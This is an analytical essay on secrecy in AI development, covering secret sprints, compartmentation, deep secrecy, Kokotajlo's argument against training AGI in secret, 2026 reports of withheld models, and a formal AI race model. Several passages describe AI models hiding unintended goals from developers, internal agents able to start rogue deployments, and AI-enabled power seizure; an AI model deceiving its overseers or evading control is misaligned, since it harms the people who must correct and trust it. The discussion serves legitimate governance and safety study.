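# Secrecy in AI Development: Secret Sprints, Unverifiable Race Claims and Their Effects on Oversight, Trust and Exit

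## What is kept secret, from whom, and why

Secrecy in AI development is the deliberate withholding of information about advanced AI systems by the companies and governments that build them. Nearly every developer keeps some secrets. Companies restrict access to the files that make up their most capable models, governments classify military work, and both tend not to discuss projects still under way. Much of this is ordinary prudence, but some kinds of concealment may make a catastrophe more likely because they let a developer take large risks unobserved, leave rivals guessing about one another, or keep people inside a project from learning enough to object.

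Whether concealment has these effects depends on what a developer hides and from whom. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as having several dimensions, each of which comes in degrees. A laboratory can publish its safety research but keep its code secret, or brief its government but tell its competitors nothing. Secrecy varies in the same way, and arguments about "secrecy" in general tend to go wrong by overlooking this.

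### Three things to hide, four audiences

Secrecy of method means hiding how developers build a system: the source code, training data, algorithms and weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Secrecy of capability means hiding what the system can do. Secrecy of existence means hiding that the system exists, which also hides its methods and capabilities, since nobody can ask about a model they haven't heard of. Developers can hide a system's methods or capabilities without hiding its existence. For example, a company may advertise a model's programming skill to every customer while giving no outsider access to the weights.

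The groups denied the information differ in what they could do with it. Rivals, whether firms or states, could copy the system or change their pace. The public could prepare or protest. Overseers (regulators, legislators, inspectors) could compel the developer to act. The project's staff could fix a problem, refuse to do the work, or leave.

| What the developer hides | Rivals | The public | Official overseers | The project's own staff |
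|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Cannot copy the system or build on it | Outside researchers cannot look for flaws | Must rely on the developer's account of its safeguards | Know their own component but not how the parts combine |
| Capability | Must guess how far ahead or behind they are | Cannot prepare for new kinds of fraud or disruption | Cannot tell when a model has become dangerous | Cannot judge the stakes of their work |
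| Existence | May not know that they have a competitor | Has nothing to ask about | Have no occasion to inspect | Colleagues outside the project carry on unaware of it |

Suppose two laboratories have each trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems. The first keeps the weights on secured servers and shares them with nobody outside, but gives a regulator its test results. In the grid's terms, it keeps its method secret from every outside audience and discloses its capability to one. The second laboratory tells neither the regulator nor its rivals that it has a new model.

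The hazards inside the two buildings are the same. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists them in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025): outsiders may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model may pursue goals nobody intended while staff are training or using it. None of these requires a public release. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a system inside its own organisation, is enough, and theft requires only that the weights are stored on a disk.

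The first laboratory's regulator can ask for tighter security, a second round of tests or a delay, all without holding the weights. The second laboratory's regulator has no reason to ask for anything, and a rule requiring tests before public release would not cover a model that the laboratory only used internally. METR concedes in a footnote that hiding a model's existence or capabilities, as the second laboratory does, gives some security through obscurity, presumably because thieves are less likely to go after a model they have not heard of. The first laboratory gives up a little of that protection, since a briefed regulator might leak, but this seems a small loss compared with having a regulator that cannot respond at all.

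A developer in the second laboratory's position could attempt a secret sprint, a concealed period of full-speed AI development meant to gain a decisive lead before outsiders can respond. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large-scale AI work often takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power. Such a data centre is hard to hide, but its owners can much more easily conceal what they are training there and how well the result performs.

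### Compartmentation and special access

The grid includes a column for staff because organisations can keep parts of a project secret even from the people building it. They do this through compartmentation, which means dividing the project so that each person learns only what their own task requires. This rule is usually called "need to know", and neither rank nor general trustworthiness is enough to satisfy it.

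Governments have the most detailed rules on secrecy. In the United States, the strictest form is the special access programme, which adds controls to ordinary classification. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024) reserves these controls for information under exceptional threat that normal classification cannot protect well enough, and for cases where a statute requires them. Under the Department's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024), broad "umbrellas" contain compartments, which contain sub-compartments, and each of these counts as a programme. A security clearance alone does not give access to any of them. According to ClearanceJobs, a trade news site, a clearance makes a person eligible for classified information at a given level, but access to a special programme typically also requires a validated mission need,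 further vetting and a formal induction known as being "read in". A person can lose that access without losing the clearance.

These programmes also differ in how far their existence is itself secret, and the government's categories closely match the grid. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes acknowledged programmes, whose existence officials may admit, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is classified. The Department of Defense must report both to Congress. A third category, "waived" programmes, is exempt from the normal reporting rules, and the Federation says only eight legislators, all senior members of the defence committees, may be told about one. A US Air Force policy directive (2017) has a slightly different list. It allows access for the chair, the ranking minority member and the staff directors of the defence and intelligence committees, and lets the Secretary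 of Defense or the deputy approve others. The department maintains that waived programmes remain subject to congressional oversight, which is formally true, but the few people who carry it out cannot consult most of their colleagues.

Companies use simpler forms of the same arrangements. A firm may give a project a code name, restrict its files to one team, and tell employees not to discuss it with colleagues at the next desk. It relies on access permissions and employment contracts, where a state relies on classification law. But while a few legislators are entitled to know about even a waived programme, outsiders learn of a code-named company project only if a law requires disclosure or the company chooses to disclose it.

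Compartmentation limits what a thief or spy can steal and what a careless employee can give away, but it also limits what honest employees can work out. An engineer may understand one training technique thoroughly without knowing what the finished system can do, or whether another team has already found it dangerous. Compartmentation can also hide the evidence for a race claim, which is the statement that a rival is close enough, and determined enough, that one must hurry. Staff who hear the claim but cannot see the evidence still have to decide whether to go along or exit. Exit means leaving a race or a project, and the term applies to firms and states as well as individuals.

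### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

An employee who knows that her manager held a closed meeting about her performance does not know what the manager said, but she can ask, complain or start looking for another job. If she does not know about the meeting, she can do none of this. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele used such cases in 1988 to distinguish shallow secrets, which the excluded person knows or suspects exist, from deep secrets, which she is unaware of. *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), applies the distinction to governments and finds that it needs revision.

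The same secret may be deep to some officials and citizens and shallow to others, so Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree. He measures it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sort of people can matter more than the number. In his running example, the Central Intelligence Agency plots to kill a foreign prime minister. Telling a few more intelligence officers changes little, because they share a training and an outlook, but telling a few Justice Department lawyers may end the plot, because their job is to enforce the law, which forbids it. Timing also matters, because if the public hears of the killing just after it happens, the plot was still a deep secret for all practical purposes, since nobody outside could have influenced it.

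He uses these measures to define a deep government secret. A small group of similarly placed officials conceals the secret's existence from the public and from other officials, who therefore cannot learn about, check or influence what the group does with the information. Ordinary tools of accountability fail here because it is difficult to request information that one does not know exists, as Unredacted (2010) noted in writing for people who file requests under the US Freedom of Information Act.

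How deep a secret is also depends on how it is described. Americans in the Second World War expected their government to be developing weapons, but hardly any expected a nuclear one, so Pozen allows that the atomic bomb programme was a shallow secret if described as weapons development and a deep one if described as nuclear weapons development. The same ambiguity applies to AI. Everybody assumes that a leading laboratory is training its next model, but outsiders who know only that would not know if the model could do most of the laboratory's own research. A laboratory can therefore be truthful about its general plans and still keep a deep secret.

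Pozen was writing about states, and part of his argument does not apply to companies. Citizens have a claim on what their government does because it acts in their name and spends their taxes, and a private laboratory does neither. His argument about consequences applies better. A group that conceals a project's existence hears no outside criticism, so its errors and shared assumptions go unchallenged. Deeper secrecy also does not reliably protect the secret. Dissenters inside a deep secret have few people they can raise an objection with, so Pozen suspects they may be more likely to go straight to the press.

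### Which reasons exclude which people

The most straightforward reason for secrecy is to prevent theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and nobody can recall the copy. This justifies keeping the weights from rivals, the public, most employees and even regulators, who can usually do their work without them. Preventing theft is also the one common reason for secrecy that applies to the project's own staff, because insiders can steal or be careless. But it is a much better reason to restrict access to the weights and code than to keep employees from knowing what their own system can do.

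Fear of misuse justifies keeping dangerous details, such as a working method for making a model help with a weapon, from those who might use them. In practice, that means the public and hostile states. The same fear is a reason to inform overseers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the developers who spend most on computing will probably meet dangerous capabilities first, and that others will reach the same capabilities later as costs fall. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Society can build defences in the time between first discovery and wide availability, but a developer that hides a dangerous capability from its government leaves less time to do so.

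Developers keep secrets from competitors to protect their commercial advantage and to deny rivals a lead. Economists have long argued that a firm that cannot keep an idea to itself will struggle to profit from it and may invest less in finding the next one. Bostrom agrees but adds that some incentives remain under openness, since copying takes time and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Pilz and colleagues use a simple formula to show how secrecy can create a lead. They write an AI model's performance as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money a developer invests in computing, *f*ₕ converts money into computing operations, and *f*ₐ, the efficiency of the algorithms, converts operations into performance. A rival with enough money can match the investment and buy similar chips, but it cannot match the efficiency of algorithms it has never seen, so keeping them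 proprietary widens the gap.

This is a good reason to keep methods from rivals, but a poor reason to keep capabilities from a regulator if the regulator can keep them confidential. It might not be able to. Sastry and colleagues, who favour more government visibility into AI computing, list leaks of sensitive commercial and strategic information among the risks of that visibility.

The last reason, avoiding scrutiny, is the only one aimed directly at overseers, and it is the weakest. It has some merit, because people deliberate more frankly in private and an early alarm can do harm. Pozen imagines health officials who are studying an unfamiliar virus and say nothing for a while, for fear of starting a panic over something harmless. But frank discussion only requires that its content stay private. Everyone knows that the justices of the US Supreme Court confer behind closed doors, and the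 conferences still work well enough. And when officials hide the whole matter, the people who would face scrutiny are the ones deciding that it would do no good. A developer might also want to hide its capabilities to keep the state from taking control, since Bostrom notes that openness about them would show a government when and where to step in.

### Bostrom's trade-off

Bostrom wrote when researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and he asked whether even more openness would be good for the world. His main argument against it is that openness makes competition closer. If every developer has the same algorithms or even the same code, the remaining differences come mostly from computing power and data, and more developers end up close to the front. The leader then cannot pause without losing the lead. Suppose that making an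 advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work after the system is otherwise finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with only a month's lead would be overtaken by somebody less careful. The same problem arises with any safety measure that makes a system slower or less capable.

On this argument, keeping methods secret reduces the danger because it preserves a lead that the leading developer can use to work on safety. But the lead only makes it possible to pause. It gives the developer no reason to do so, and a developer that expects to win may go faster instead.

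However, Bostrom also notes that secrecy keeps outsiders from improving a system's performance and safety, and he suggests that safety suffers more. Developers get constant objective feedback about whether their system works but much less about whether it is safe. This leaves more room for wishful thinking about safety, which outsiders could correct. He offers this as speculation, and it is plausible but unproven.

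His view of openness therefore depends on what a developer discloses. Openness about safety techniques seems to him unambiguously good if it does not reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about goals and governance, because competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but may also intensify the race. Openness about science and code worries him most, at least late in the development of advanced AI.

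The lateness matters because findings published years before the critical stage will have spread by then anyway. A developer might therefore publish freely at first and stop when the stakes rise. Bostrom saw that this plan would undermine one of the main attractions of openness, which is that it reassures others that no small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. A developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not given that assurance. By January 2025, METR was warning about laboratories that develop models in secret and announce them only on release.

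## Secret sprints: the argument that they are dangerous, and whether one could stay hidden

Three months after METR's warning, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had worked at OpenAI, argued that this kind of secrecy could end in disaster even if everyone keeping the secret meant well. His essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, appeared in April 2025 on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he leads. He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Those tasks include AI research, so a developer with AGI could start using it to build better AI before anyone outside knew the system existed.

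### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo did not number his premises, but the argument has six steps:

1. AI that can do the work of the best AI researchers may arrive before the end of the decade.
2. A developer could conceal such a system for months.
3. The developer's leaders will want to conceal it.
4. Only a few dozen people will therefore work on making the system safe and checking that it is, and a similarly small group will decide which of their warnings to act on.
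5. If the system has goals its developers did not intend, these people will probably fail to notice, and the result could be a catastrophe.
6. If the system does what its developers want, a tiny group will hold unprecedented power over everyone else.

The argument depends on its first four steps, but it does not require predicting whether the safety work will succeed, because the last two steps cover both outcomes.

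The claim about timing looks stronger now than it did in April 2025. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explained that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a given task from a brief instruction, with people still supervising. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (TIME, 2026) observed that companies warning about self-improving AI are also working to build it. But leading a supervised task is well short of replacing the best researchers. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore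 and colleagues, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though it would not have covered an undisclosed one.

For the second step, Kokotajlo guessed, without offering data, that three to nine months typically pass between a capability first existing inside a company and the company announcing it. He expected leaders to aim for a longer delay once they had AGI. Companies would tighten security and divide their staff into smaller groups. Automated research would also need fewer people than earlier secret projects such as Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Maven, which analysed drone footage for the US military. He acknowledged that he would be wrong if AGI turned out to need training that is hard to hide, such as learning from millions of conversations with customers.

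The leaders would want secrecy because they would fear a public backlash and that competitors might race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear being shut down. Kokotajlo nevertheless expects them to tell the White House, even if their intentions are bad. If the President knew nothing and an employee blew the whistle, he might close the project. If the leaders had already told him that the technology was dangerous and that China must not get it, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The President could not evaluate the safety evidence himself, and he would hesitate to bring in many outside experts because any of them might leak. The secret would still be deep by Pozen's measures, even though the head of government knew it, because the people added to the circle would also want to keep it quiet.

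The fifth step depends on the difference between failures that a system tries to hide and failures that it does not. If a model is bad at some task, its developers will notice and retrain it. If a model has unintended goals and hides them from its developers, testing may not reveal them. One such failure could be enough once the model is more capable than its overseers and has access to most of the company's systems. Kokotajlo expects at least a few failures of this kind when development is hurried and largely automated.

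METR has since found some support for this concern. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it studied the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the companies' most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main finding was that these agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. "Plausibly" and "minimal" are important qualifications, and an agent that can start a rogue deployment may not be able to keep it going.

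It is less clear how much openness would help. Kokotajlo estimates that it would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the models and the safety case, and a handful of reviewers will surely miss errors that thousands would catch. But more reviewers help most with errors that someone has the skills to find, and a model that can deceive its own developers might deceive outsiders too, especially if they have less access.

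### Power in a few hands

Kokotajlo thinks that if the safety work succeeds and the developer has obedient AI far more capable than people, the few who control it could use it to take over the US government, and later the world. Taking power normally requires the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom may refuse, but a group whose AI can do all of their work needs far fewer of them. If the group has kept the AI secret, people who would want to resist will not know they have a reason to.

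He does not assume that the group starts with any such plan. In his example, leaders who made reckless decisions during development worry that they will end up on trial if they give up control, so they ask their AI how to avoid that. Each step they take afterwards may look to them like self-defence. He gave up the idea that the best protection is to make sure good people get to AGI first, because he thinks they would be tempted too.

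Six of the 25 researchers whom Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed in 2025 raised the concentration of power as a risk of automated AI research. One, a former employee of a leading AI company, feared that the first developer to achieve it would gain permanent control over the field.

One reader, replying to *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on a discussion forum, doubted that openness would prevent any of this. The reader argued that whoever chooses the AI's goals will hold power. Developers who keep quiet will hold it themselves, and telling the President will hand it to the President. If they go public and try to set up a democratic process, either the government will take it over or its results will be close to random, because nobody has a faithful way to combine the preferences of billions of people.

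If this is right, disclosure is not enough to spread power, but it could still help. Kokotajlo claims only that an extreme seizure of power is less likely when the rest of society knows what is happening. Legislators, courts, employees and rival companies have some influence over a developer before its AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, but they can use it only if they find out in time. The reader is right that disclosure does not settle who should choose the goals.

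### Why he changed his mind about openness

Kokotajlo used to share Bostrom's worry about openness and also feared that the winner of a close race might use AI to seize power. He gives several reasons for changing his mind.

He had expected the announcement of a milestone to make rivals speed up, but he now thinks they would be racing about as fast as they could anyway. A serious slowdown would require an international agreement to proceed cautiously, and secrecy does nothing to bring one about. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does.

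He had also been treating openness as a single scale, from publishing weights and code to complete secrecy. He now favours telling the public what the latest systems can do and letting outside scientists study them and criticise the safety case, while keeping the weights away from terrorists. In the terms used earlier, he wants to end secrecy of capability and existence but keep much of the secrecy of method.

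He says he is not confident in any of this, and is even less confident in his specific proposals. The claim that rivals are already moving as fast as they can seems to me the weakest part.

### What researchers expect companies to do

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed also expected AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use by companies or governments, according to the abstract. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profit organisations.

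The body of the paper gives a more cautious breakdown. Twenty participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six had mixed views, such as that it would vary by company. The two counts differ, perhaps because "increasingly reserved" is a looser description that includes some of the mixed answers. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public and customers, not necessarily hidden from the government.

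Twelve participants gave competitive advantage as a reason, since selling a model that speeds up research would speed up rivals' research too. Ten mentioned limited computing power, because chips used to serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1,000,000 in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting it out. Six mentioned security, including the danger that competitors would train cheaper imitations on a public model's answers (distillation).

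On the other side, ten participants thought financial pressure would push companies to release. A startup founder argued that secrecy is less likely than people think, because companies have to show investors growing revenue and "holding a model back is expensive". Seven expected governments to step in, and one of the seven imagined an FBI raid. A company can also keep its strongest model for research and sell a weaker one derived from it. This seems to me most likely, because it brings in revenue without giving up the advantage.

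The study has limits as evidence. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven took part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who agree to spend an hour discussing self-improving AI probably take the idea more seriously than those who decline. The first author alone developed the categories for the interviews, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions for some of the counts. Above all, the participants were predicting what companies would do, and most of the useful evidence on what companies have done came later.

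### Models that companies held back

Delaying a model's release is not new. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4 in 2023. But a company can delay a release without keeping the model secret. In several recent cases, a company has announced a model that it wouldn't let anybody use.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, at least a week before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April without opening it to the general public. The model had probably existed for longer. Information about what it could do continued to come out after the announcement. In late July, more than three months later, the Israeli news site Srugim reported in *חוקרים טוענים* (2026) that Anthropic had announced a further result. Mythos Preview had used around 60 hours of computation to find an unknown mathematical weakness in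 HAWK, a proposed encryption method that experts had been studying for about two years.

OpenAI disclosed its progress in mathematics in a similar way. Srugim reported that in May 2026 the company announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for about 80 years. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #190* (2026) that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds more problems in early October, when the model behind them was still unavailable to the public. Mathematicians could check the proofs, but they could not find out what else the model was good at, such as AI research, because OpenAI had chosen which results to publish.

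Anthropic's unreleased models from the second half of 2026 are the best test of Kokotajlo's guess. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express reported that METR described three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The oldest had existed for three or four months when METR described it, and the newest for two months at most. These lags are at or below the low end of Kokotajlo's range, but outsiders learned of the models in this detail only because Anthropic had invited METR in. Otherwise the lag would presumably have been longer. Even a lag of a few months makes an agreement to slow down harder to keep, because each party learns late what the others have done.

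The models were important mainly as evidence of how fast progress was. Anthropic scores its models on an index that combines many tests. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, it judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

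In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump with Mythos. He thought the internal models made that reading untenable. Specialists had greatly underestimated the speedup. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

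Anthropic's own publications had not corrected the mistake. In its August risk report, the company wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private numbers, according to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (2026). Anthropic's statement was literally true, but METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL quoted it in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). The difference mattered because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI could produce two years of progress in one. The company has since said in an IPO filing that it has crossed that threshold.

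This was not a secret sprint. Anthropic had announced that Claude was leading a quarter of its research, had let METR see sensitive data, and had let many of its employees use its strongest model. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees who used that model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive on average, which doesn't suggest that access was limited to a few dozen people. But if outside specialists could misjudge the pace of a company that was telling them this much, a company that wanted to mislead them could probably do so for months. I think the second step of the argument therefore holds, at least for the pace and level of progress. The third step, that leaders will want to hide everything, fits the evidence less well, because companies that need investors like to announce breakthroughs and have so far been selective about what they reveal.

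### Visible data centres and talkative staff

A large data centre is hard to hide, but counting its chips reveals only how much the developer could do. The developer can move chips from serving customers to research without building anything. A big enough shift might make service slower or more expensive, but customers would have trouble telling this from ordinary congestion.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. The company was using more computing power than before, but an outside observer who tracked only that would have missed the doubling of pace. Satellite pictures don't show how much research AI companies have automated or how much computing they assign to experiments that AI directs, and Sarma and colleagues note that there is no systematic reporting on either.

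Staff can expose a secret project even when its buildings don't, because people change jobs, talk to friends and sometimes go to the press. Three of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed doubted that companies could keep an advantage for long, citing employees moving between firms, espionage and the chance that others would make the same discovery. Kokotajlo replies that automation shrinks the group that has to keep quiet. A project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need a few dozen people, whom the leaders could choose for their loyalty.

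Outsiders may also not believe a leak, because they have heard claims about remarkable new models many times before, often from the companies themselves. An employee who knows only one piece of a divided project may be unable to prove the rest, and Kokotajlo expects the White House to help discredit anyone who speaks out. Leaks would probably end a sprint's secrecy eventually, but a sprint only has to stay hidden until it achieves its aim, which could take three months or three years depending on how fast AI improves AI.

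### How large a lead secrecy could buy

Many researchers think progress will be too gradual for anyone to get far ahead in secret. In interviews by Field and colleagues, only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the 25 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. One participant at a leading company complained that people imagine self-improvement will suddenly start working one day, when it is already happening bit by bit.

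The lead a developer gains from a secret sprint depends heavily on its speed. If the developer works at *s* times the old pace of progress for *T* months, and its nearest rival works at *r* times the old pace, the developer's lead grows by (*s* − *r*) × *T* months of progress at the old pace. The table assumes that the rival has not sped up (*r* = 1) and takes *T* from the two ends and the middle of Kokotajlo's range for how long the sprint stays hidden.

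| Developer's pace compared with the old pace | Lead gained in 3 months | Lead gained in 6 months | Lead gained in 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3 times | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 20 times | 57 months | 114 months | 171 months |

The philosopher Toby Ord defends the lowest figure for Anthropic. As Rodriguez explains, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had not redacted, and not the main part. METR's central estimate was 2 times, and the top of its range was 3 times. The last row comes from Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*,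 which cites interview research with AI researchers that put the possible speed-up at between 2 and 20 times. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has suggested even more extreme possibilities, because perhaps a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest advances today, and a company with AI of the same quality could run thousands or millions of copies.

At the speeds METR measured, a secret sprint would gain a useful but not overwhelming lead. Doubling the pace for six months would gain six months, about enough for the extra safety work in Bostrom's example if the developer used the time that way. Even this overstates the lead, because rivals also use AI in their research. If the rival were working at 1.5 times the old pace, the same sprint would gain only three months. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models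 than against its own past, possibly because Anthropic was catching up.

The lower rows of the table matter if the speed-up grows during the concealment. METR found no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the following year, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. It could not rule out that progress would become much faster within six months. A developer starting a sprint could not rule this out either, and might gamble on it.

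Gradual progress is more reassuring about concentrated power than about unnoticed errors. A group needs AI well ahead of its rivals' AI to dominate everyone else. But a developer can lose control of a model once it can outwit the people checking it, and it makes little difference whether a competitor has a similar model two months later.

### Whether disclosure would speed up competitors

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions with an argument that applies to disclosure generally. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might give others "a roadmap" for going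 faster, which would make the risks worse.

This is a reasonable case for keeping methods secret, and Kokotajlo's compromise mostly allows for it. The public learned that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before without learning how. But that fact alone is useful to a competitor, because a company unsure whether to devote more of its computing to automated research will be less unsure after reading that the approach has doubled a rival's pace.

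Kokotajlo would reply that the competitor was already racing as hard as it could, but events in 2026 count against this. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, and according to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. Companies that can choose to slow down can presumably also choose to speed up, so what they learn about each other may affect how fast they go. If they did slow down, news of one company's breakthrough might end the slowdown, though a company that only suspected a hidden breakthrough might speed up too. Kokotajlo's argument therefore has to weigh the harm from extra speed against the benefit of extra scrutiny, and it would still favour disclosure if the benefit were greater.

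### Hidden from the public but not from rival states

Foreign governments can learn about a sprint in ways the public cannot. They can hack a company's network, recruit an employee or place an agent among new hires, and they have analysts who know what to look for. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI caught an employee planting a listening device in October 2026, and he wondered how many other spies there were. The incident alone does not show who the device was for, and one case is little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

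A secret sprint can stay hidden from the public even after a rival government's spies discover it. An intelligence service that has penetrated a laboratory has strong reasons to keep quiet, because an announcement would expose its source and prompt the laboratory to improve its security. It may also prefer to copy the work without alerting the American public. Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project, which he says Stalin knew more about than Congress did.

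Protections against leaks also affect spies and the public differently. A spy needs only one source, who can remain anonymous and whose reports other intelligence can corroborate in private. The public needs someone to speak openly and persuade people who cannot check the claims themselves. Dividing the staff into small groups makes espionage harder, but it hinders credible public disclosure even more, because honest employees, unlike spies, usually don't look at material they aren't allowed to see.

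The usual justification for hiding a project's existence is weaker if the rival government already knows about it, because secrecy then mainly hides it from legislators, independent scientists and voters. Kokotajlo suspects that company leaders and officials will exaggerate the harm disclosure would do. He thinks a published safety case and a list of capabilities would mostly tell China things it already knew or could not use to go faster. This reasoning does not apply to weights and code, which a foreign intelligence service may have failed to steal and could use immediately.

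It also relies on the spying being good. Kokotajlo thinks the Chinese government will very likely know what is happening, but he has no direct evidence, and better security could leave the government with only fragments of information. It might learn that an American company had moved most of its chips to research and stopped releasing its best models, without knowing whether the company was two months or two years ahead.

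## When ignorance of a rival's position makes a race safer

A government that cannot tell whether a foreign laboratory is two months or two years ahead may rush to catch up, but it may also take more care than it would if it knew the race was close. The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives some support to the idea that ignorance is safer. In the model, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own. If the model is right, announcing what a new system can do may make a disaster more likely, even if the announcement does not reveal how to build the system.

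### A race decided by capability minus safety

Armstrong and colleagues imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, because its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

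Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds the rival winning. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it would take almost any risk to avoid losing.

The upper limit μ determines how much a team can gain by cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to its score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, this rarely changes who wins, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by taking fewer precautions.

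Armstrong and colleagues work out the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice, under three conditions. With no information, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With private information, each team knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

### Two teams that care only about winning

The simplest case has two teams and *e* = 1. With no information, both teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

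- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*ne*), capped at 1. For two teams with *e* = 1, this is μ/2. If μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If μ = 2, both choose complete safety and the risk is zero.

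With public information, the leader has to consider how close the runner-up is. Suppose its lead, Δ, is 0.2. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with any level below 0.3. A level just below 0.3 would give the runner-up nearly a 30 per cent chance of success, whereas losing is worth nothing to it when *e* = 1. The leader would prefer to be more careful, but it cuts its own safety to 0.2 so that the runner-up can't overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The leader still wins, but with an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

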